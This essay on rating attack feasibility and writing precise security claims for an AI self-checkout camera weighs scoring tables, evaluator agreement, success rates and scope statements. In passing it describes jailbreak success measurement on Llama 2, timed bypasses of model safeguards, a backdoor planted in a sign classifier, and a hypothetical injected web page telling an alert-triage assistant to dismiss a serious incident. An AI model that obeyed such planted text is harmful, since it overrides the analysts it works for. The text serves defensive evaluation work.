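Three ways of buying chocolates at the price of crisps show what the rule can determine. All three need a proficient attacker, easy access to the till and standard equipment.

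| Route | Time | Knowledge | Generic total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the weights, if the vendor uses a free model | Up to a day | Public | 4 |
| Use weights stolen from the vendor | Up to a day | Sensitive | 11 |
| Train a surrogate model | Up to a month | Public | 8 |

The download dominates both other routes, so no change to the points could make it the hardest. Neither of the other two dominates the other, because the stolen-weights route needs sensitive knowledge and the surrogate route takes a month. The surrogate route scores lower only because the table gives 7 points for sensitive knowledge and 4 for a month. If sensitive knowledge were worth 3 points, the stolen-weights route would score 7 and become the easier one. Like Fenaux and Kerschbaum's ordering of attackers, the dominance rule often gives no ranking, but it avoids rankings that depend only on the choice of points.

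Breier and Hou use dominance to decide what to fix first. If anyone can read a key through an open debugging port, testing whether the key leaks through the chip's power consumption can wait. Once the manufacturer closes the port, measuring power consumption may be the easiest attack left. Similarly, limiting queries at the till achieves little while attackers can download the camera's weights.

The exact points may matter less than these examples suggest. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting compared the automotive table with HEAVENS, a scheme that gives each factor 0 to 3 points and leaves out time. Across all 256 combinations of the four shared factors, the two methods gave the same level in 189 cases and never differed by more than one level.

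However, Röttgermann and colleagues had to supply a value for time, and they set it at half the sum of the other four factors, so time always rose and fell with that sum. The 256 cases are all the possible combinations, not a sample of real attacks.

The formula assumes that attacks requiring more skill, secret information and equipment also take longer. That is plausible when comparing different attacks, but within a single attack, a more skilled attacker usually finishes sooner. An evaluator who combines a beginner's time with a specialist's expertise gets a total that is too high, because the specialist would need less time.

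### Whether evaluators agree

The car industry has used attack-potential ratings under ISO/SAE 21434 since the standard appeared in 2021. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) describes a supplier's first months with the standard and discusses its limits for rating attacks realistically and consistently. According to Breier and Hou, Greiner and colleagues found that analysts understood the window of opportunity very differently. *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the industry's methods depend heavily on expert judgement but give no measure of confidence in the result. These reports from practice don't include how often two analysts disagree.

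Breier and Hou calculated how much a score can change while the product stays the same. In their example, an electromagnetic pulse disturbs a chip so that it accepts software it should reject. The attack needs no confidential knowledge, so the knowledge factor is always 0. The automotive standard converts the total score into a feasibility rating, where high feasibility means an easy attack.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Access | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
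|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to attack this type of chip | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low |
| Repeats a published attack on their own unit | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High |
| Repeats it in a workshop with the car for hours or days | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Repeats it without permission to touch the car | 1 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 21 | Low |

The four ratings of one attack on one chip cover the whole scale, and each is reasonable for its attacker. This shows that analysts have to agree on an attacker model before they can expect to agree on a score. The same two researchers produced all four ratings, so the example doesn't measure disagreement between analysts.

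They also have to use the same table. Breier and Hou list 17 points for an attack of up to six months under ISO/SAE 21434, while Röttgermann and colleagues list 4. With 4 points instead of 17, the first attacker's total falls from 27 to 14, and the feasibility rating rises from very low to medium.

Researchers have measured how often assessors agree on related scores. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors graded the strength of security controls from 0 to 3 in 30 cases. They gave the same grade in 60% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%.

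An error of one level on a four-step scale can change the sum considerably. In the generic table, moving from moderate to difficult access adds 6 points, which is the width of the whole band of totals from 14 to 19. If two evaluators agreed on each of the five factors 60% of the time, independently, they would agree on all five only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Some of their differences would cancel out in the sum, though, and others would not change the verdict.

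*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) had a more encouraging result. Eight people rated threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, judging 21 separate items for each threat. The severity band calculated from each set of answers matched an earlier rater's band in 111 of 120 cases. The participants had practised on two examples, and the questionnaire told them which system design to assume. The study measured severity rather than effort, and the earlier rater could have been wrong. Still, the result suggests that practice cases and a fixed setting help raters agree, which supports the smartcard laboratories' use of reference ratings.

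Averaging experts' judgments also helps. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 experts ranked attacks from easiest to hardest. Their individual rankings differed, but their combined rankings were more consistent. Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that all the experts share, though, such as not knowing that a public software library now does the difficult part of an attack.

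A laboratory without a panel could at least report a range. For the checkout patch, the range would be 8 to 14 points, with a note on the two judgements that account for the difference.

### Whether the effort stays the same

Once somebody publishes the attack on the chip, the points for time fall from 17 to 1, even though the chip hasn't changed. Smartcard evaluators allow for this by scoring the discovery of an attack and its repetition separately. Breier and Hou instead rate every attack by what it takes to repeat it, unless there is evidence that the attacker must redo the search on each unit. They do this because cars can stay in service for well over a decade, long enough for attack methods to spread. They also reopen a rating when somebody publishes an attack on the same family of components.

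That rule would suit neural networks, since researchers often release working code with their papers.

AI agents can also reduce the effort of the first attack. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, although experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without discovering it. An evaluator who used those two years as a guide would have given the maximum of 19 points for time, but 60 hours earns 1 point.

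The generic table has no factor for money. An evaluator's score for an attack that uses $100,000 of AI services could therefore vary by 7 points, depending on whether the evaluator classifies the services as standard equipment, because anyone can buy them, or as bespoke, because they are very expensive.

A single success doesn't show how often such attempts fail. A signature scheme is also a mathematical object, so an agent can study it entirely on a computer, whereas a person still has to carry the patch to the checkout, however much of the preparation an agent does. Agents therefore reduce the time and expertise an attack needs much more than they reduce the need for access.

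Even so, an agent could change a rating substantially. The second evaluator gave the checkout patch 14 points, including 4 for a month's work and 6 for an expert. If an agent let a layman do the same work in a day, the total would drop to 4, and a camera that could have passed at AVA_VAN.3 would fail at every level.

The Common Criteria community and GlobalPlatform's attack experts have begun to discuss the problem. Meanwhile, a laboratory can date each rating and state which AI tools it assumed the attacker had and what they could cost, so that the shop knows when the rating needs review.

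### Attacks that succeed only some of the time

A patch that fools the camera in one frame out of ten neither works nor fails. Smartcard evaluators deal with unreliable attacks by counting the time needed for an even chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the attacker needs n attempts:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

That means 7 attempts at a success rate of 10% and 139 at 0.5%. The evaluator can then convert the attempts into hours.

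At a staffed till, a failed attempt can also get the thief caught. If that happens with probability q, the chance of succeeding before being caught is:

p / (p + (1 − p) · q)

For a patch that works 10% of the time, the thief's chance is 69% if q is 5%, but only 18% if q is 50%. This gap comes only from the difference in supervision, because the camera and the patch are the same in both shops.

The attempts also aren't necessarily independent, since the success of the printed patches that Na and colleagues tested depended heavily on the product. Repeating a bad patch doesn't help the thief, but testing several patches on a similar camera at home and taking the best one to the shop helps a great deal. An evaluator who reports a success rate therefore has to say whether the frame, the visit, the product or the patch changed between attempts.

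### Scores designed for attacks on models

Researchers have tried other ways of combining effort with success. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, kept the sum but chose the weights more carefully. They asked eight experts to compare the attributes of attacks in pairs, for example whether it is harder to obtain data similar to the training data or to control what a sensor records, and by how much. They used a standard procedure, the analytic hierarchy process, to turn the answers into weights and to identify experts who contradicted themselves, such as by ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. Those experts had to revise their answers.

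An attack's score is a weighted average of its attributes, which include damage and success rate as well as effort. The experts considered access to the deployed model file the hardest thing to obtain. Attacks that use only the model's labels, such as the boundary walk by Chen and colleagues, scored among the most severe because they require so little from the attacker.

Bitton and colleagues regard the experts' agreement on the weights, 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, as strong, but they didn't test whether two people would describe the same attack in the same way. An average also lets easy requirements make up for an impossible one, whereas Common Criteria rules out an attack with no window of opportunity, whatever its other scores.

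An attack tree avoids that problem by separating the steps an attacker must complete from those that are alternatives. Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, calculate the probability of an attack scenario like this:

P = max(error rate × ease) × product of the probabilities of the other steps

The tree uses the highest probability among the methods that could produce the misleading picture, since the attacker needs only one. The other steps, such as getting access to the model, all have to succeed, so their probabilities are multiplied. The tree also tracks the minimum number of queries, adding those for necessary steps and taking the smallest number among alternatives.

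Yamaguchi and Aoki measured the error rates on three image classifiers, with 50 test pictures, but chose the other numbers. They assigned an ease of 0.9 to a method from a public library, an ease of 0.7 to one without a library version, and probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1 to conventional steps. The result for a clothing classifier, about 0.001, is therefore not a forecast of how often attacks will succeed.

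The tree is more useful for comparing defences. Blocking accounts that exceeded a query limit reduced the clothing classifier's figure about 37-fold. Adversarial training defeated the white-box attacks and most attacks prepared on surrogates, but it increased the figure by half because one query-based attack, already the easiest route, became more successful.

*FRAME*, the risk assessment method that records digital and physical success rates separately, multiplies nearly all of its inputs. The system's owner answers questions about the conditions an attack needs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the product of the answers is the attack's feasibility. The method then takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. But a single condition that is almost impossible to meet can still outweigh all the others, because the logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number.

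Next, the method rescales the results so that the most feasible attack on the list gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. This is adequate for deciding which attack to worry about first. It would not work for certification, because adding a very easy attack to the list could lower the scores of the others, so an attack could drop below a fixed pass mark without becoming any harder.

The rescaled feasibility F is multiplied by a success rate S taken from published research. The likelihood then combines the digital (d) and physical (p) versions of the attack:

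L = 1 − (1 − F_d · S_d)(1 − F_p · S_p)

The final score is ten times the likelihood multiplied by the impact. The published formula for impact seems to contain an error, because it gives a smaller value for more severe damage, contrary to the description beside it.

Multiplying feasibility by success rate also obscures why a score is low. A physical attack with a feasibility of 0.9 and a success rate of 10% has the same likelihood as one with a feasibility of 0.1 and a success rate of 90%. Almost anybody can try the first attack, but it rarely works, and a shop would respond by watching the tills. Few people can carry out the second, but it nearly always works for them, so the shop would instead find out from the vendor who has the model's weights.

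*FRAME* tested its method on six real systems, and three experts rated its accuracy 9 out of 10 on average. The experts discussed the results after seeing the method's output, which makes agreement more likely than if each had ranked the attacks alone beforehand. They also recommended adding a question about the number of queries, since monitoring may catch an attack that needs many.

*RMF* (2024) describes a framework that reports an attack's steps, time and computing as three separate values, because the researchers found no common unit for them. It reports damage as a fourth value. In the paper's one case study, the researchers planted a backdoor in a network that reads German road signs. They recorded 21 steps, 1,037 seconds, and the use of 9% of a processor and about 8 GB of graphics memory.

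Quantities with no common unit can still be combined through an agreed conversion, such as a points table or prices. *RMF* acknowledges that it lacks the data from other attacks that would justify such a conversion.

Measurements of effort can also miss important parts of an attack. The attack in the case study poisoned half of the training pictures, but none of the effort values includes the work of getting access to them. For a contractor who supplies 2% of the checkout camera's pictures, that access would be the main obstacle. The damage value is also doubtful, because it adds four shortfalls in accuracy and similar measures, each of which can be at most 1, yet the published total is 4.62, above the maximum of 4. The individual results add up to 3.89.

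### Timing experts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures one factor directly by timing experts as they try to break a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for the second.

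That is roughly a 40-fold increase, but it would not change the score in the generic Common Criteria table, where any attack that takes up to a day scores 0 for time. In the smartcard table, the difference would be 1 point for identification. Measuring in hours is therefore a better way than the score to tell whether a defence is improving, at least while attacks take less than a day.

The time measured for an attack depends on who the experts are, what tools and information they have, and how success is defined. If the experts give up after 40 hours, the result is only that the attack takes this team more than 40 hours.

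A laboratory could run the same kind of test on the checkout camera. It could hire several proficient people, give them only public information, and time each one until they have a patch that works in, say, 20 out of 100 separate scans. This would fix the expertise, knowledge and success rate in advance, so the laboratory would only have to measure time. The individual times would also show how much attackers of the same nominal skill differ. When a more capable AI agent comes out, the laboratory could give it to less skilled people and see whether they finish sooner.

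## What a scope statement needs beyond labels and ratings

The scope of a security claim is clear when two competent evaluators, given only the scope statement, would agree on which successful attacks refute the claim. If both evaluators know every fact about an attack, including who carried it out, what it required and what effect it had, they can disagree only about what the claim covers. Even one such disagreement shows that the statement is missing something. This tests only the wording, so a false claim can pass if the evaluators agree that an attack refutes it.

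### Three claims that fail the test

Suppose the camera's vendor describes the attacker only as black-box: "The camera withstands black-box evasion attacks." An attacker buys the same camera second-hand, feeds it 2.7 million pictures over a month and watches which product names come back. The attacker uses the results to make a patch that gets chocolates through the shop's checkout at the price of crisps. One evaluator considers the claim refuted, because the attacker never saw the weights or the training pictures, and the NIST definition allows a black-box attacker query access. Another takes "black-box" to mean someone in the position of an ordinary customer, who can't run a camera day and night at home. They disagree because the claim doesn't specify the attacker's query access.

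Now suppose the vendor gives only a rating: "The camera resists attackers with Enhanced-Basic attack potential." A customer spends a month making a patch that hides the chocolates from the camera, and leaves without paying for them. Both evaluators score the attack at 8 points, and a camera with this rating should resist every attack below 14. One concludes that the claim is false because the shop lost the chocolates. The other disagrees because the camera's job is to tell products apart, and it never misidentified one. They can't settle this from the claim because it doesn't specify the attacker's goal. In a full evaluation the security target would list the threats, so this dispute arises mainly when a vendor advertises the rating alone.

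The vendor could combine the two: "The camera resists black-box evasion attacks by attackers with Enhanced-Basic attack potential." Both disputes remain, and a third is possible. Suppose a customer who has never queried the camera makes a patch that causes it to classify chocolates as crisps on two visits out of twenty. The evaluators agree that this is a black-box attack worth 8 points. One considers the claim refuted because the patch worked twice. The other thinks the camera resisted the attack because it was right nine times out of ten. The claim needs to state a success rate and define an attempt. Otherwise the evaluators could disagree about a patch that makes the camera misclassify 15 of 150 video frames while the till, which uses the majority result, charges the full price.

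### Deriving the list of elements

The rest of the list comes from the same method, which is to take a claim that lacks only one element and look for an attack that evaluators would disagree about.

| Missing element | Attack that divides the evaluators |
|---|---|
| Component version and surrounding system | The patch works only after a software update, or only while the scale in the bagging area is off |
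| Attacker's goal | The patch hides the chocolates instead of passing them off as crisps |
| Items of knowledge | A former contractor trains a surrogate model with the vendor's unpublished training procedure |
| Query terms | The attacker tests patches on a second-hand camera at home |
| Permitted changes | The customer tips the chocolates into an empty crisp bag |
| Effort limit | A university laboratory spends a year on the patch and rents a thousand processors |
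| Success rate and sample | The patch works on two visits out of twenty |
| Date or event for review | A patch that took an expert a month takes a layman with a newer AI agent one day |

The vendor has to list attackers' knowledge item by item because two attackers can each know something the other doesn't, so no single label covers both.

A scope statement also needs to define precisely which changes to an input are permitted. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft European standard on cybersecurity that went out for comment in May 2026, defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation". If a vendor promises resistance to adversarial examples in this sense, one evaluator may count a garish patch because it covers little of the picture, while another may exclude it because it completely changes the colours underneath.

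The draft's definition of a configuration is more helpful because it includes the execution and integration settings that influence a model's behavior, as well as the model's parameters. A shop that lowers the camera's confidence threshold for naming a product has therefore changed the configuration, even though the network is the same.

The eight elements may not be enough. If evaluators disagree about a new attack, the vendor has to make an entry more precise or add a new one. A claim about poisoning would also need a different list of changes the attacker may make, covering training samples, labels and code.

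### A goal for the whole checkout

Many researchers count an attack as successful when the model gives a wrong answer, but a shop that uses the model cares about what happens next. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes a definition of success for the whole system. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find out what a real attacker could do. Under this definition, they have penetrated an AI system when they can feasibly make it behave in a way that violates an operational objective, under an explicit threat model. An operational objective is an outcome the system has to preserve.

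The objective must be specific enough to test, which "the system should be safe" is not. Allahbakhsh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI assistant that sorts security alerts and must not downgrade or close a serious incident without a human analyst's confirmation. An attacker could plant text in a web page that the assistant later reads, telling it to treat the alert as a false alarm. The objective would then fail even though the attacker hadn't stolen a password or broken into a server. The paper offers a method rather than test results.

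The objective for the checkout could be that no item goes through for less than its shelf price unless the till calls an assistant. Testers who set this objective in advance can distinguish five outcomes.

| Outcome defined by Allahbakhsh and colleagues | At the checkout |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | Patched chocolates repeatedly go through at the price of crisps |
| Conditional penetration | They go through only at tills where the scale is off |
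| Behavioural susceptibility | The camera reports crisps, but the scale stops the sale |
| Non-security model failure | The camera confuses two boxes that nobody has tampered with |
| No observed penetration | None of the tested patches has any effect |

A tester who counts only wrong labels would treat the first three outcomes alike. To recognise the fourth, the tester needs a baseline run with an unaltered box, which Allahbakhsh and colleagues include in their procedure.

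Their definition of a violation leaves one gap because it includes behaviour that "materially contributes" to a failure. If the scale raises an alarm but a hurried assistant waves the customer through, evaluators could disagree about whether that phrase applies, whereas the price on the receipt is easier to agree on.

A vendor that sells only the neural network can't promise anything about receipts, because they also depend on the scale and the till. It should state the goal in terms of the network's answers and list the rest of the checkout as an assumption.

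### What a success rate has to include

A success rate also depends on how the tester counts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that a rate is meaningful only with a criterion for success, a distribution of goals that the tests sample, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The paper studies jailbreaks of language models, but the arithmetic also applies to patches.

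In one comparison they re-examined, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The researchers had given the new method 392 answers per request and judged the most promising one, while the older method got a single answer. If a request works only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is:

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

Simply repeating a request can look like a powerful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues submitted 160 unaltered requests to the model Llama 2, 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers more random. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study with the same requests had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, although it used a different judge of harmfulness.

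A patch that works on 1% of purchases would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent visits. The vendor therefore has to specify whether the rate applies to a frame, a purchase or a series of visits.

An average also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. A thief can pick the easiest product, so the claim should cover the product the thief chooses. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect in Llama 2. The average success rate for single tries stayed near 20% across most settings, but the success rate for the best of 49 tries rose as the answers became more random, because more requests had at least a small chance of working.

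The sample also has to match the goal. One set of ten test requests was meant to test whether models broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a model would clearly break the rules by complying with only one of the ten. A vendor would make a similar mistake by testing swaps between snacks with the same price, because those swaps cost the shop nothing.

Errors in judging success can distort a comparison too. If a program decides which attempts succeeded, the measured rate is on average:

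measured rate = h · α + f · (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, h is the share of real successes the program recognises, and f is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Checking receipts against shelf prices avoids most of this problem.

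Finally, the evaluators need a rule for deciding when the results support or refute the claim. If the claim is fewer than one success in 100 purchases, no successes in 300 purchases with one patch would be enough support. If the true rate were 1%, seven or more successes in 300 would occur only about 3% of the time, so seven is a reasonable threshold for refuting the claim, and one to six successes would be inconclusive.

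If a tester tries 50 patches like this, there is about an 80% chance that at least one reaches seven by luck. The rule should therefore require the same patch to reach seven again in a second series.

### What a security target already records

In Common Criteria, the security target serves much the same purpose as a scope statement. Before the evaluation, the developer and the evaluator use the security target to agree on "the exact scope of the evaluation". Afterwards, the seller and the buyer use it to agree on what the evaluator examined.

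| Element | Place in a security target |
|---|---|
| Version and surrounding system | Product name and version, boundary of the TOE, permitted configurations |
| Attacker's goal | The harmful action and the asset in each threat |
| Knowledge, queries, permitted changes | The description of the threat agent, or assumptions about the environment, but with no separate entries |
| Effort limit | The AVA_VAN level |
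| Success rate and sample | None |
| Date or event for review | None |

Every configuration that the product's instructions allow has to meet the requirements, so if shops may turn off the scale, the camera has to pass without it. Common Criteria also doesn't allow assumptions about how the TOE itself behaves. The vendor can assume that an assistant watches the tills, but not that patches don't affect the neural network.

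The security target has no place for a success rate because the evaluation ends in a pass or a fail. The evaluators' manual for Common Criteria calls for test records detailed enough for another evaluator to repeat each test and get an equivalent result. That suits a software flaw that can be exploited every time. If an adversarial patch works 10% of the time and two evaluators each try it ten times, there is a 45% chance that one sees at least one success and the other sees none.

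The manual comes closest to addressing success rates in its advice on when analysis can replace a physical test. An evaluator may extrapolate from a first test to show that an attack will probably succeed after a certain number of attempts. Like the smartcard method, this approach counts a low success rate as a delay and leaves out the attacker's risk of getting caught.

Common Criteria allows a security target to define new requirements where the standard catalogue has none, so a vendor could write one that specifies a maximum success rate and a test procedure. The biometric standards already combine Common Criteria with measured error rates.

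The vendor can set the effort limit more precisely than the AVA_VAN level does by limiting each of the five factors separately. The manual already requires the evaluator to report all five, with their points, for every exploitable or residual vulnerability.

### Two readings of a resistance claim

"The camera resists attackers with Basic attack potential" can mean that no successful attack exists at or below this level, or that evaluators found none with a given amount of effort. Testing supports only the second reading. It can disprove the first by finding one adversarial patch that works, but it can't prove it, however many patches fail. A vendor with a certified defence can claim that no successful attack exists, but only within the perturbation set that the proof covers.

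The manual's wording encourages the first reading. Under Common Criteria, the evaluator has to determine that the product "is resistant to an attacker possessing a Basic attack potential". But how thoroughly the evaluator searches for vulnerabilities depends partly on their experience with the type of product. For AVA_VAN.2, the 2022 manual lists research papers among the sources to consider but doesn't specify how many the evaluator has to read.

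How much a fruitless search should reassure the shop depends on how likely the evaluators were to find an attack. Suppose there is an even chance that an easy attack exists, and that a good team would find it 70% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the attack exists falls from 50% to 23%:

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.23

If another team works independently and also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8%. It would hardly change if that team only repeated attacks the vendor had already blocked. Tramèr and colleagues bypassed 13 defences that had done well in their designers' own tests, so the quality of the search matters more than the number of failed attempts.

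The absence of findings is even weaker evidence about harder attacks. FMV notes that evaluators typically don't recognise weaknesses that require very high attack potential. At AVA_VAN.2, it asks them to report only residual vulnerabilities in the next category up, Enhanced-Basic. A report that lists no Moderate attacks is therefore no evidence that the camera would withstand one.

The vendor should still write the claim itself in the first sense. An attack could refute "No patch within these limits works on more than one purchase in 100", whereas "Our evaluators found no working patch in four weeks" remains true whatever anybody discovers later. The vendor can publish the evaluators' search as evidence for the first of these claims, including the sources they read, the number of patches they tried and the hours they spent. Allahbakhsh and colleagues similarly treat unsuccessful tests as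 establishing only that the tested scenarios failed under the stated assumptions.

### Whether a complete claim is too narrow

A vendor could object that so much detail makes a claim useless. The claim would cover only one software version, patches up to 10 centimetres wide and 30 practice scans, while a real thief might use a slightly larger patch or a 31st practice scan. A vendor could also abuse the detail by setting each limit just below what a successful attack needs.

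A detailed claim can still be broad. A limit of 10 centimetres covers every smaller patch, and "unlimited queries" is as precise as "30 scans" but covers far more. The shop can't rely on the extra breadth that a claim giving only a level may seem to have if evaluators disagree about whether the level includes it.

Sharp limits are a problem if the camera's resistance falls steeply just beyond them. To address this, the vendor can report the attack's success rate for several patch sizes. The exact limit hardly matters if the rate rises from 0.5% at 10 centimetres to 0.8% at 12, but the shop should know if it jumps to 40%.

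The objection is more convincing when a shop wants to compare products. If one vendor's claim allows larger patches and another's allows more scans, neither claim covers the other. Levels are still useful for this comparison. Common Criteria expects buyers to compare products using evaluation results, and a retailers' association could write a protection profile that fixes the goal, the permitted changes and the success rate for all vendors. The shop could then shortlist cameras by level and read the full statements for those on the list.

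Levels also help laboratories plan their tests. Each level limits which attacks the evaluator has to try, so the laboratory can estimate the work before seeing every detail of the claim.

### The completed statement for the camera

Suppose the vendor leases its cameras to shops and takes them back afterwards, so customers can't easily buy one. It also supplies the scale and the till with the camera, so it can make a claim about the whole checkout.

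The scale is important because a detector like the one Na and colleagues tested would probably fail on its own. The printed patches in their tests hid snacks in most frames. A scale can detect a packet that the camera missed or one with the wrong weight. The thief's best remaining option is to make the item look like a cheaper product of about the same weight.

Once every element is filled in, the evaluators can agree about the attacks they disputed. The patch from the second-hand camera doesn't refute the claim, because the claim excludes attackers who have a camera outside the shop. The shop can see this exclusion and ask what happens to cameras that go missing. The patch that hides the chocolates counts as a success if the customer puts the box on the scale and no alert follows. The patch that worked on two visits out of twenty justifies a full test series, whose result determines whether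 the patch refutes the claim.

The statement also avoids the dispute over whether a month's work on a patch scores 8 or 14 points. It allows the attacker to adapt published programs and excludes the vendor's training procedure, so evaluators only have to check what the attacker used.

| Element | The vendor's claim |
|---|---|
| Version and surrounding system | Camera software 4.2 with standard settings, at a till with a working scale that calls an assistant if the weight doesn't match |
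| Attacker's goal | To get a snack through the checkout for less than its shelf price without an alert, whether the camera names a cheaper product or misses the snack; the attacker chooses the snack and the product to imitate |
| Items of knowledge | Everything the vendor has published, including the network's design, and whatever a customer can learn by photographing and weighing the goods; not the weights, the training pictures, the training procedure or the details of any defence |
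| Query terms | Up to 30 practice scans with patches at the shop's tills, each showing only the product and the price; no access to a camera of this model elsewhere |
| Permitted changes | One printed patch of up to 10 by 10 centimetres, in any colours, on the snack's own packaging; the customer may hold the snack at any angle and then puts it on the scale, but doesn't alter the contents, lighting, equipment or software |
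| Effort limit | One month's work by one person who can run and adapt published attack programs, with one graphics processor and up to $1,000 of AI services |
| Success rate and sample | Fewer than one purchase in 100 for any such patch; seven or more successes in each of two series of 300 separate purchases, with the patch unchanged, refute the claim |
| Date or event for review | 1 December 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes the network, any of the excluded information leaks, the camera becomes available outside shops, or somebody publishes a new attack on this network design |
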